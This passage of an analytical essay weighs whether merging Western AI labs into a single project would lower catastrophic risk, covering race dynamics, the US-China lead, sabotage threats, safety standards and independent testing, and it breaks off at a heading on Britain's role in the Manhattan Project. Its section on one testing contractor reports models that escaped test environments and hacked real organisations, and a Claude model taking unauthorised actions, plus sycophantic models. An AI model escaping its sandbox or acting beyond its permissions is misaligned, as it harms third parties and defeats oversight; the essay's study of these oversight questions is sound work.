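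According to Anthropic, no incident prompted the six-week delay to its next model, but outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post still concludes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pre-training and planned to spend those weeks on further training anyway. If so, the delay barely slowed Anthropic.

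An earlier sacrifice may have been larger. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

However, Altman reportedly warned his staff that month that OpenAI must not lose ground, even while companies or governments worked out how to coordinate. His warning suggests that a lab whose chief executive is considering a merger will keep racing until one happens, though it does not show that OpenAI cut any particular test.

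The labs do slow down, usually by weeks or a few months, and most readily after a scare or when they are ahead. But they avoid promising to stop for as long as safety requires even if their rivals keep going.

### Races to the top

Competition also gives labs reasons to be safer. Forethought suggests that rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. A single project would lose this scrutiny and these incentives.

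The best evidence for a race to the top is that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023. Williams and Freund note that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In the February version of its policy, Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it had strong evidence that they worked better and could match them at a similar cost.

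A leading lab's influence can also lower other labs' standards. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's old policy will use the new one as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Amodei concedes that leading has another drawback. A race to the top works best for the company in front, but staying in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, which does more harm than good if the race to superintelligence moves faster.

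A race to the top probably works best for practices that outsiders can see. The recruits in Amodei's example can praise a published safety policy, but they are unlikely to know whether a lab cut an internal test from six weeks to three, so the lab gains little reputation by keeping it at six. Competition may improve published policies while weakening the safety work that outsiders can't see. Advocates of a merger should focus on that unseen work, and opponents should explain how competition would protect it.

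### Rules that slow every lab

Regulation could protect the hidden work without a merger. In the four-lab example where nobody knows anyone's skill, each lab takes precautions of 0.5. If a law required every lab to take precautions of at least 0.9, the risk would fall from 50% to 10%, even though the labs would want to win as much as before.

In practice, no inspector can measure precaution on a scale from 0 to 1. A lab required to run a list of tests might run them all and cut safety work that isn't on the list. The evaluators and waiting periods that Amodei proposes would make this harder, because evaluators inside the lab could see more than the test results.

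Anthropic's policy supports this alternative. After explaining why it cannot act alone, the company writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. It does not propose a merger there. Williams and Freund replied that a company that favors third-party oversight should campaign harder for regulation, which Amodei partly did with his legislative outline in November.

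Forethought concludes that a single project would mean less racing among Western labs, "but maybe not a lot less", because the alternative might be well-regulated labs that compete on safety. That seems right if the regulation is likely to pass and work. If it isn't, the merger would reduce racing much more.

### A race that moves indoors or abroad

Part of the race among labs might continue inside a merged project, although advocates often assume that a merger would end it. Teams might compete for chips, for promotion or for the right to build the project's main model.

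The race model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose three separate labs have an enmity of 0.8, $\mu=1$, and nobody knows anyone's skill. The risk of disaster is then 58%. If the labs become three teams in one project and mind losing to each other half as much (an enmity of 0.4), the risk falls to 17%. But it would stay at 58% if the project rewarded the winning team as much as the market rewards a winning lab, unless managers enforced precautions that the teams would not choose themselves.

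The merged project might still race against China if fear of China made its leaders hurry. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

An example shows how much these effects could reduce the merger's benefit. Suppose each lab now tests a new model for four weeks and would test it for 16 if it had no rival anywhere. An advocate credits the merger with 12 extra weeks. But competition between the project's teams shortens testing by two weeks, and fear of China shortens it by another four, so the project tests for ten. If a realistic law would have made separate labs test for eight, the merger adds two weeks, a sixth of what the advocate claimed.

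Opponents make a similar mistake if they assume that the law and the race to the top would leave nothing for a merger to improve. The project in the example still tests for longer than the regulated labs, and two weeks might be enough to find a serious fault.

An assessor could partly predict from the project's design whether racing would continue inside it. If several teams train competing models and the first to finish gets the next allocation of chips, much of the race will have moved inside the project. Another warning sign would be that team leaders can shorten safety tests without outside approval. After the merger, an assessor could check whether tests get shorter before internal deadlines and whether leaders cite China as the reason.

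The labs' records could show how much competitive pressure a merger could remove. For each model, an assessor would want the planned and actual length of testing and the dates of rivals' launch announcements. A merger could make a large difference if labs regularly cut tests short just after a rival's announcement. If tests last as long as planned whatever rivals do, the advocate needs another reason to merge.

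## Estimate the effect on the race with China

A faster American project could make the race with China less dangerous by giving the United States a larger lead. Forethought expects the most dangerous step to be the one from AI that roughly matches people to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Safety work matters most during that step because that is when AI could first threaten humanity's survival. A country that is well ahead by then can pause and still be first, so moving faster earlier gives it more time to be careful when the danger is greatest.

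The argument works only if a merger really lengthens the lead and if somebody then spends the lead on caution.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one index. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps between four and 14 months. The figures run to December 2025, and scores for individual models are imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, with an error range of 140 to 153, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.

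A newer figure suggests a shorter lead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The strongest models with published weights were mostly Chinese at the end of 2025. If that is still true, China has been at most about four months behind this year.

Press reports in April made the lead sound smaller still. Fortune (2026) wrote that China had nearly closed the gap, and The Next Web (2026) put it at 2.7%, both citing a report from Stanford University. The scores come from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and ByteDance's had 1,464. The 2.7% appears to be the 39-point difference divided by ByteDance's score. That percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Under the usual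 formula for these ratings, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is close to a tie, but Arena measures which answers people like, while Epoch's index includes harder problems.

All these measurements cover only released models. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months this year, so the labs' internal lead may be longer than the public one. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is at the high end, and he has an interest in people believing that the lead is long but fragile. A range of four to twelve months seems fair.

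### Each side's computing power

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably supplied China with 660,000 *H100-equivalents* (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), or about a third of its total. That implies a total of about two million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the time, according to Epoch AI, so a project that pooled every AI chip in China would have had only slightly more computing power than one American lab.

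Chinese factories will not close the gap in computing power soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

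The gap with China depends heavily on US export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in a year, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the sale would more than double China's stock of computing power. A government that wants a longer lead can therefore start by tightening its export rules, which doesn't require merging labs.

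### What pooled chips would buy

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project with the country's AI chips and a budget like the Apollo programme's, about 0.8% of GDP or $244 billion a year, could carry out a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and 500 times the largest run as of mid-2025. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho think the government could arrange this by giving the project priority for new gas plants.

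Most of that growth would come from spending more money. Pooling alone would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five, which they equate to moving ahead by about a year. If the size of training runs grows fourfold a year, a 4.5-fold increase equals about 13 months of growth.

A year is probably too high an estimate of the lead in time to AGI, because better algorithms also drive progress and pooling chips does not speed them up by the same factor. If algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, they improve by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which combines with the fourfold annual growth in computing to give progress of about 11 times a year. A one-off jump in computing by a factor of $k$ is then worth $12\ln k/\ln 11$ months, or seven and a half months for a jump of 4.5 times.

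Merging the labs would not give the project 4.5 times the computing power of the largest lab, which is Berg and Ho's figure. Five American companies, mainly cloud providers, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and most of it probably does not go to frontier AI. The government would have to take chips away from cloud customers to reach 4.5 times. If only three labs pool their chips, two with 1.7 million H100-equivalents each and one with one million, the merged project has 2.6 times as much computing power as the largest lab had, which is worth just under five months.

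Even those months are uncertain. Berg and Ho point out that a much larger training run needs preparatory experiments, which take time however many chips a project has. Forethought adds that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several. The best-run of three labs is also likely to be better managed than an organisation assembled from all three, and good management can speed up progress as much as a lot of extra chips.

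### From a lead of four months to a lead of two

Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 28 months away. The table shows how the US lead changes as each effect of a merger is added. The numbers are illustrative, but the four-month gain from pooling is close to the estimate for three labs.

| | US reaches AGI in | China reaches AGI in | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs | 24 months | 28 months | 4 months |
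| Pooled chips speed up the US | 20 months | 28 months | 8 months |
| China reacts | 20 months | 25 months | 5 months |
| Changeover delays the US | 23 months | 25 months | 2 months |

A merger lengthens the lead only if pooling gains more months than are lost to the changeover and China's reaction combined. Here pooling gains four months and those lose six, so the lead shrinks by two months. AGI also arrives a month earlier, so everyone has slightly less time to prepare.

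Different guesses give very different results. If pooling gained seven months, the changeover delayed work by one month and China did not respond, the US lead would grow from four months to ten. If pooling gained three months, the changeover delayed work by six and China sped up by six, China would arrive five months before the United States. Nobody knows these quantities well enough to rule out either case.

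The table's estimate of three months for China may be too low, because a country gains more from pooling its chips when they are scattered than when they are already concentrated. If China's largest AI developer controls a fifth of the country's chips, pooling them all would multiply its computing power by five and, by the same formula as before, gain it about eight months. Pooling would be hard because China's stock mixes Huawei and Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. But Forethought is right that China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States.

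### Who can spend the lead

The calculation so far leaves out the best argument for merging, which is that a merged project could use more of its lead over China to pause development. When several labs compete, each can pause only for about as long as its lead over the next American lab before it falls behind. If that lead is one month, a lab can pause for about a month, even if the labs are four months ahead of China. A merged project could pause for nearly two months, even if merging had cut the lead over China to two months.

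A realistic law, such as Amodei's waiting period, would make all the labs pause together, so they could use most of the four months without merging. A merger is better than leaving the labs to compete with no law, but worse than a law that works.

It also loses if the project refuses to pause. Forethought warns that if Washington merges the labs to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a longer lead. A director who stopped training while Chinese engineers caught up would have to defend the decision to the politicians who had funded a race. If the project were willing to use only a quarter of its lead, an eight-month lead would allow a two-month pause, and a two-month lead would allow a pause of about two weeks. The Manhattan Project continued after its original rival dropped out, as a later section describes.

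Advocates could reply that the law creating the project could require the pause. Hastings-Woodhouse's board of experts, with power to block training runs, is one way to do this. This would help, but Congress could change the law in a week if a Chinese lab announced a breakthrough. A safer design would also avoid describing the project as a race, since the founders' stated reason for creating it will constrain its later leaders.

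If Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take many years, the difference between a two-month pause and an eight-month pause matters little.

### Sabotage

China could respond to a merger by slowing the American project down instead of speeding up its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that it would. The paper criticises what it calls the monopoly strategy, in which one government project tries to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it. It describes a compound in the American desert, easily visible to satellites and staffed partly by Chinese nationals because so many top researchers are Chinese. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China not to wait for the project to finish, because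 China would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded and would suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the AI.

They call the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes a bid for dominance can expect rivals to disable its project. The attacks would escalate by steps:

- Spies read the developers' messages and find out what to target.
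- Saboteurs covertly spoil training runs, for example by making chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Missiles hit the data centres.
- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that burying the data centres would not solve the problem, because it would take three to five times as long as normal construction and still leave the threat from insiders and hackers. They want the powers to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from one that serves ordinary customers.

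A merger would make sabotage more effective. Suppose a covert operation has a 40% chance of delaying its target by six months. Against a single project, the expected delay is 2.4 months, more than the two-month lead in the example. Against three nearly level labs, a saboteur would have to succeed three times to delay them all, which has a 6.4% chance if the attempts are independent. If any attempt failed, at least one lab would continue on schedule. Government protection would therefore have to cut the saboteur's chance of success from 40% to about 6% to make a single project as hard to delay as all three labs.

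But the argument also applies to the separate labs that exist now. China has as much reason to fear three American companies close to superintelligence as it has to fear one project, and Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the stand-off as already the default. Only the danger that a merger would add counts against merging, and it comes from putting everything under one organisation and from announcing to the world that the organisation is meant to win. A merger could avoid the announcement more easily than the concentration.

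China might also react by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought mentions a blockade as a way for China to slow an American project. It would be expensive for China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The Chinese government might still accept those losses if it expected to lose everything otherwise.

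### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a deeper objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act to survive. They argue that, on these assumptions, a rational China would keep up by stealing the American project's results if its spies could get in. If they couldn't, China's remaining option would be to attack before the project finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war.

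They see three ways for the United States to escape this, and none of them works well. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing. The United States might hide its progress, but power use, construction and the movements of researchers would give it away. Or China might think it has a good chance of winning and so have less reason to attack, but that requires a close race, in which neither side has months to spare for safety.

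This last point weakens the argument that moving faster now would let the West be more cautious later. A lead long enough for a comfortable pause is also long enough to frighten China into attacking. The merger's advocates want a long lead and tend to assume that China won't try to stop it from growing.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weakest in its assumption of a decisive advantage, which they adopt from their opponents without defending. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligent attackers. If he is right, China has less reason to strike first and the United States has less reason to hurry. Matthew Rendall and his co-authors reply that mistaken fears can start wars too. A government in a crisis may act on what it thinks a rival's AI can do,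 and AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile stockpiles.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries should agree not to build superintelligence, and they think the incentives allow it. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If $p$ is now the chance that the other country holds back, the same calculation as for the distrustful labs gives an average score of $10p$ for holding back and $1+p$ for racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever $p$ is above one ninth, or about 11%.

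That is a very low bar, and it depends on setting the prize for racing alone at 2. They set it so low because the winner might still lose control of its AI, provoke a war or turn into a dictatorship. Someone who thinks the winner would probably be fine might set it at 9, and then $p$ has to be above one half. At 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough. People who want to race and people who want a treaty disagree mostly about this number.

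A merger could make a treaty easier to verify. Katzke and Futerman note that inspections have worked in the past when a weapon was easy to tell apart from civilian technology and was separate from the rest of the economy. Inspectors might find it easier to check one project at a few known sites than three companies that each use the same chips to train frontier models and serve customers. But the offer of inspections would have to come with the merger, because if it came two years later, China would already have reacted.

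### What China has done and said

The Chinese government does not seem to be in the race that American advocates describe. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not trying to reach AGI. Rendall and his co-authors agreed in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". These are outsiders' judgements of a secretive government, which could change its plans without announcing it.

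Chinese industry has expressed varying confidence about catching up. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that in 2025 a Huawei executive claimed domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American export controls. Huawei sells those chips, and Epoch's production estimates contradict him. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were playing down the prospect of overtaking the United States.

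When Washington restricted chip exports, buyers in China found some of the chips elsewhere and Huawei made more of its own. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI takes the difference as a sign of chip smuggling.

Advocates of a merger could use Chan's evidence to argue that China would hardly react, but they would then have to explain why the United States needs to merge its labs to beat a country that isn't racing. The evidence also describes how China has responded so far, while the American labs compete with each other and sell to the public. The US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project in 2024, and China does not appear to have started one in reply, which is mildly reassuring. But the United States didn't start one either, so nobody has seen how China would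 react to a real one.

### Holding China's pace fixed

People who estimate the effect of a merger often change the American date but keep the Chinese one fixed. In the table, they stop at the second row and conclude that the lead has doubled from four months to eight. The error is easy to make because American analysts know far more about American chips than about Chinese intentions, and because keeping the Chinese date fixed looks more careful than guessing how it would change.

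Some opponents make the opposite mistake of assuming that China would match every month the United States gained. China can't do that just by spending more, because it can't buy enough chips. It could still pool the chips it has, relax its own safety rules, steal more or sabotage the American project. Each of these options has limits, which an assessor can try to estimate separately.

In the example, pooling gains four months and the changeover loses three, so the merger shortens the lead if China speeds up by more than one month in response.

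## Compare one safety standard with several independent checks

A longer lead helps only if the merged project uses the time to find its own mistakes. The project could apply one safety rule to every frontier model in the West and put all the labs' safety researchers to work on the same problems. But there would be no outsiders of comparable skill to notice what it had missed. This is a loss, but people tend to overrate it, because the labs check each other much less than one might expect.

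### What a single project could standardise

The labs' rules differ in ways that are hard to justify. Hastings-Woodhouse compares how often three labs' safety frameworks, as they stood in 2025, called for dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI was to test each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. A single project could use the shortest interval for every model.

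A merged project could also keep to its rule more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this as a key advantage of a government project, which could set one list of thresholds for stopping work, with no rival able to gain by stopping later. The thresholds still need a lot of research, because many current tests measure skills far below the level that could cause a catastrophe. She wants tests that show, for example, whether a model could guide an amateur through designing and releasing a biological weapon. Such tests are expensive, and a merged project would pay for each one only once.

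Labs would benefit from pooling their findings as well as their money. Companies do much of the research on how to test models for harmful behaviour and publish it late or never, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Suppose three labs each have 100 safety researchers, and 40 at each lab build roughly the same tests. That leaves 180 people for other safety work. If a merged project built the tests once, it would have 260. But some of the duplication is useful. If two teams build the same test separately and get different results, at least one has made a mistake, and they can look for it.

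The project could also decide how to use AI systems that carry out research. A lab with competitors has strong reasons to use them to build better models. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project list the safety problems these systems should work on and limit how much they may speed up development, since research that goes 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of human review. She does not say what share of the budget or the chips should go to safety. Advocates who promise that a merged project would use its lead for safety should say what that share would be and who could change it.

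### When the one rule is wrong

A single safety rule could be wrong, though advocates of a merger often assume it would be right. Suppose any safety rule has a 30% chance of containing a serious mistake, such as letting staff use a new model before anyone has tested it for sabotage. A single project then has a 30% chance of applying a bad rule to every frontier model. If three labs write their rules independently, the chance that at least one has a bad rule is 66%, but the chance that all three do is 2.7%.

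Which of these numbers matters depends on the danger. For AI takeover, the urn argument applies: one bad rule may be enough, so 30% is much better than 66%. If people can repair the damage, as when a model flatters its users, a lab with a good rule can show the others what they got wrong, so the 2.7% matters more. Someone who mainly fears AI takeover therefore has a good reason to prefer a single rule, even a mediocre one. In this example, the single rule is better as long as its chance of a serious mistake is below 66%.

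A legal minimum standard would combine some of the benefits of a single standard and independent checks. It would raise the standard at the weakest lab, and the other labs could still do more than the law required. A mistake in the minimum would affect every lab, but a lab that noticed it could correct it in its own work without permission.

### What goes when the rivals go

Forethought points out that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. Hastings-Woodhouse faces this problem in staffing her proposed supervisory board. The project may have drafted many or even most of the labs' staff, so she suggests recruiting from independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. These groups are small, and she adds that few people know both AI and auditing.

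After a merger, employees could no longer move to a competing Western lab. Anthropic began when a group of OpenAI's staff left to start their own lab, which added both a second approach to safety and another competitor to the race. A researcher who thought the single project's tests were inadequate could resign but could not work on frontier models anywhere else in the West.

Hastings-Woodhouse instead proposes a formal channel for dissent, modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people, preferably from outside the objector's chain of command, would review each complaint. Someone else could present it to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal. She admits that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and that whistleblower law may not cover them. In a competitive industry, a manager who ignores a good researcher risks losing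 her to a rival, even without a complaints procedure.

Users would also have fewer models to compare. A hospital that puts the same case to two companies' models may notice that one of them is overconfident. If every product used the same model, the hospital might mistake that overconfidence for a limit of the technology.

### How many faults three checkers miss

Suppose a team that tests a model has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, and so a 40% chance of missing it. If three teams test the model independently, the chance that they all miss the fault is only $0.4^3$, or 6.4%.

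Correlated failures shrink that gain. Suppose a share $c$ of all faults is invisible to every team, perhaps because the teams all learned the same methods, and each team still finds 60% of all faults. A team then misses a visible fault with probability $m = (0.4-c)/(1-c)$, and three teams all miss a fault with probability $c + (1-c)m^3$.

| Faults that no team can see | One team misses | Three teams miss | Six teams miss |
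|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 40% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Even a modest shared blind spot greatly reduces the benefit of having several teams. If no team can detect a particular 20% of faults, three teams catch only about as many as 1.7 independent teams would, and adding three more hardly helps. Adding a team that looks for faults differently could help much more.

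The table also shows that a merged team would have to find about 94% of faults to match three independent teams. If the three teams share a blind spot that hides 20% of faults, the merged team would need to find about 79%, nearly all of the 80% that are visible to any team. Pooling staff might achieve that, or it might shrink the blind spot by combining the labs' methods.

All of this assumes that three teams examine the same model. Opponents of merging usually get this wrong, because three labs provide three checks on a model only if they examine each other's work. A lab tests its own model before release, but its rivals usually can't test it until it is on sale. If three labs each have a model with one such fault and each checks only its own, the chance that at least one fault gets through is $1-0.6^3$, or 78%. For a single project with one model and one such fault, the chance is 40%.

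Suppose the rivals check the model briefly, and each has a 20% chance of finding a fault that the lab itself missed. All three labs would then miss about 26% of faults. That is better than the 40% the lab would miss alone, but the rivals would find the extra faults only after the public had started using the model.

### Shared data and methods

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how alike the labs' models are. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

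The company that made a model mattered less than the model's accuracy. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often on the first leaderboard, and about seven points more often on the second after also allowing for other features. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often than two average models. Frontier labs build the most accurate models, so their models probably vary less than the number of labs suggests.

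Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed common origin. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 and several of Anthropic's Claude models sometimes made the same mistake with high confidence, and all four models tested got six of the questions wrong. The sample is tiny, and one comparison used 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

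These tests measure knowledge, not safety, and most of the models are now old. The results still matter here because labs increasingly use models to check other models. When Bowman and colleagues tested OpenAI's models, one Claude model ran thousands of simulated conversations and another scored the results. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. A single project that used its own models as judges would be especially prone to this bias, though judges from another frontier lab would share many of the same errors.

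### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each lab switched off some of its safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results on the same day in August.

Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic's team reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions in tests of whether they made up facts, and that they resisted attempts to get around their safety training less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did. Anthropic's team also judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved as its own models, and a company would have little reason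 to publish that about a rival if it weren't true.

It is less clear how much the labs learned that they didn't already know. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's own research priorities, but it valued some unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. This suggests that the labs' tests overlapped a good deal but not completely, so the middle rows of the table may be roughly realistic.

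Every model except o3 struggled with *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them too much. The testers could see this fault, so it was not a shared blind spot, and o3's results showed that it was avoidable. OpenAI had made both o3 and the sycophantic GPT-4.1, so the useful comparison here was between two kinds of model and did not require two companies.

In this exercise, the rival labs fell well short of fully checking each other's models. The models were already on sale, so the results came too late to stop a release. Anthropic's team could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Its software suited Claude better, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of the conversations. A merged project could remove all these obstacles by giving every tester full access before release, but the testers would then work for the same organisation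 as the people they were checking.

Bowman and colleagues expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising. They think it is more practical for labs to publish their tests so that others can use them. That would raise the standard at careless labs, but if every lab used the same tests, they would all miss the same faults.

### One contractor, four labs

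In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the open internet during hacking tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. All four labs had hired the same contractor, an Israeli start-up called Irregular, as Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traced the incidents disclosed by then to a single underlying issue. The company confirmed in September that Google's case was part of the same issue, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

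Constantin reads this as a problem with one supplier, while others had seen four labs losing control of four models. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". Both points hold when judging independence, because there was one cause but each lab had its own chance to notice, and for months none did. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, and the company admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly.

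The discovery of this problem is the best recent evidence that rivals help each other find mistakes. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a separate incident. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July, found all three of its incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July and urged other labs to search too. Irregular told the other labs concerned in late July. So one lab's disclosure led a second lab to search, and that search probably helped the other two labs learn about their own cases.

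A single project might have found the problem sooner, because it would have had one set of records to search and one order could have started the search everywhere. But it might also never have found the problem. A public disclosure prompted the search, and a secret government project might have told nobody about the attack on Hugging Face.

Rivalry did not make every lab open about its incidents. Google's happened in May, but the public heard about them only in September. Google told reporters it had seen no need to disclose them because they had not harmed the companies involved. Irregular, which depends on the labs for business, timed its account to follow its customers' statements. A legal duty to report incidents within a fixed time would have addressed both delays without a merger.

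Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, which protects all its customers at once. But Irregular argued in August that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. If it was right, this shared rule has made tests safer for all four labs but may also have made them less informative.

An outside tester with a different method has already found something that a sealed test could not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model that it had deliberately given internet access. The institute is a government body, so it could test a single project in the same way if the project let it in. A private tester would be in a weaker position, because it would lose its only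 frontier customer if it offended the project, whereas a tester that offends Anthropic today can still work for Google.

### Rival teams inside one project

A merged project could try to replace the lost checks with competing teams of its own, as Hastings-Woodhouse's design partly does. She would give each approach to safety research its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work, and let teams merge if one approach looked especially promising. A separate audit team would try to show how the project's safety methods could fail. Before each stage of the work, another team with no part in managing the risks would estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

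Teams like these would have one advantage over today's rival labs, because they could examine every model before anyone used it. Suppose two internal teams each find 60% of faults, and 30% of faults are in a blind spot they share. That blind spot is larger than separate labs' would be because the teams have the same employer, data and tools. Together they would miss 31% of faults. Three separate labs that also each found 60% would miss 40% if they checked only their own models, but 21% if they fully checked each other's and had a shared blind spot of 20%. So internal teams could find more faults than labs mostly do today, but not more than labs would if a law required them to open their models to each other or to several outside evaluators.

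The comparison assumes that the internal teams stay separate. Forethought objects that safeguards inside a single project are a matter of policy, so its leaders could remove them more easily than a company can remove its competitors. A director short of time could merge the audit team into the group it audits, and colleagues hoping for promotion may not protest. A government can keep rival teams separate, as the United States did when it kept a second nuclear weapons laboratory to compete with the first. To do the same, an AI project's second team would need a budget that the director could not cut, its own contractors and test software, and the right to take its findings to Congress.

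It is possible to measure how independent two safety teams are. Someone both teams trust could plant 100 known faults in a model and have each team search for them separately. If each team finds 60, independent teams would both miss about 16. If they both miss 30 or more, the second team is adding little, and the money would be better spent on a team with different methods. The same experiment would work on today's labs. Until someone runs it, claims about how much safety their rivalry adds are as speculative as claims about the merged project.

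## Test the claims against the Manhattan Project

Advocates of a merger often cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It combined the work of two countries, tried to keep a very large secret, pursued several technical methods at once and had a chance to stop when its main rival dropped out. Each of these features bears on a claim people now make about a single AI project.

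An atomic bomb needs *fissile material*, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. One kind is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other is plutonium, which nuclear reactors produce. Making these materials took most of the project's money and labour, far more than designing the bombs did.

### How Britain joined

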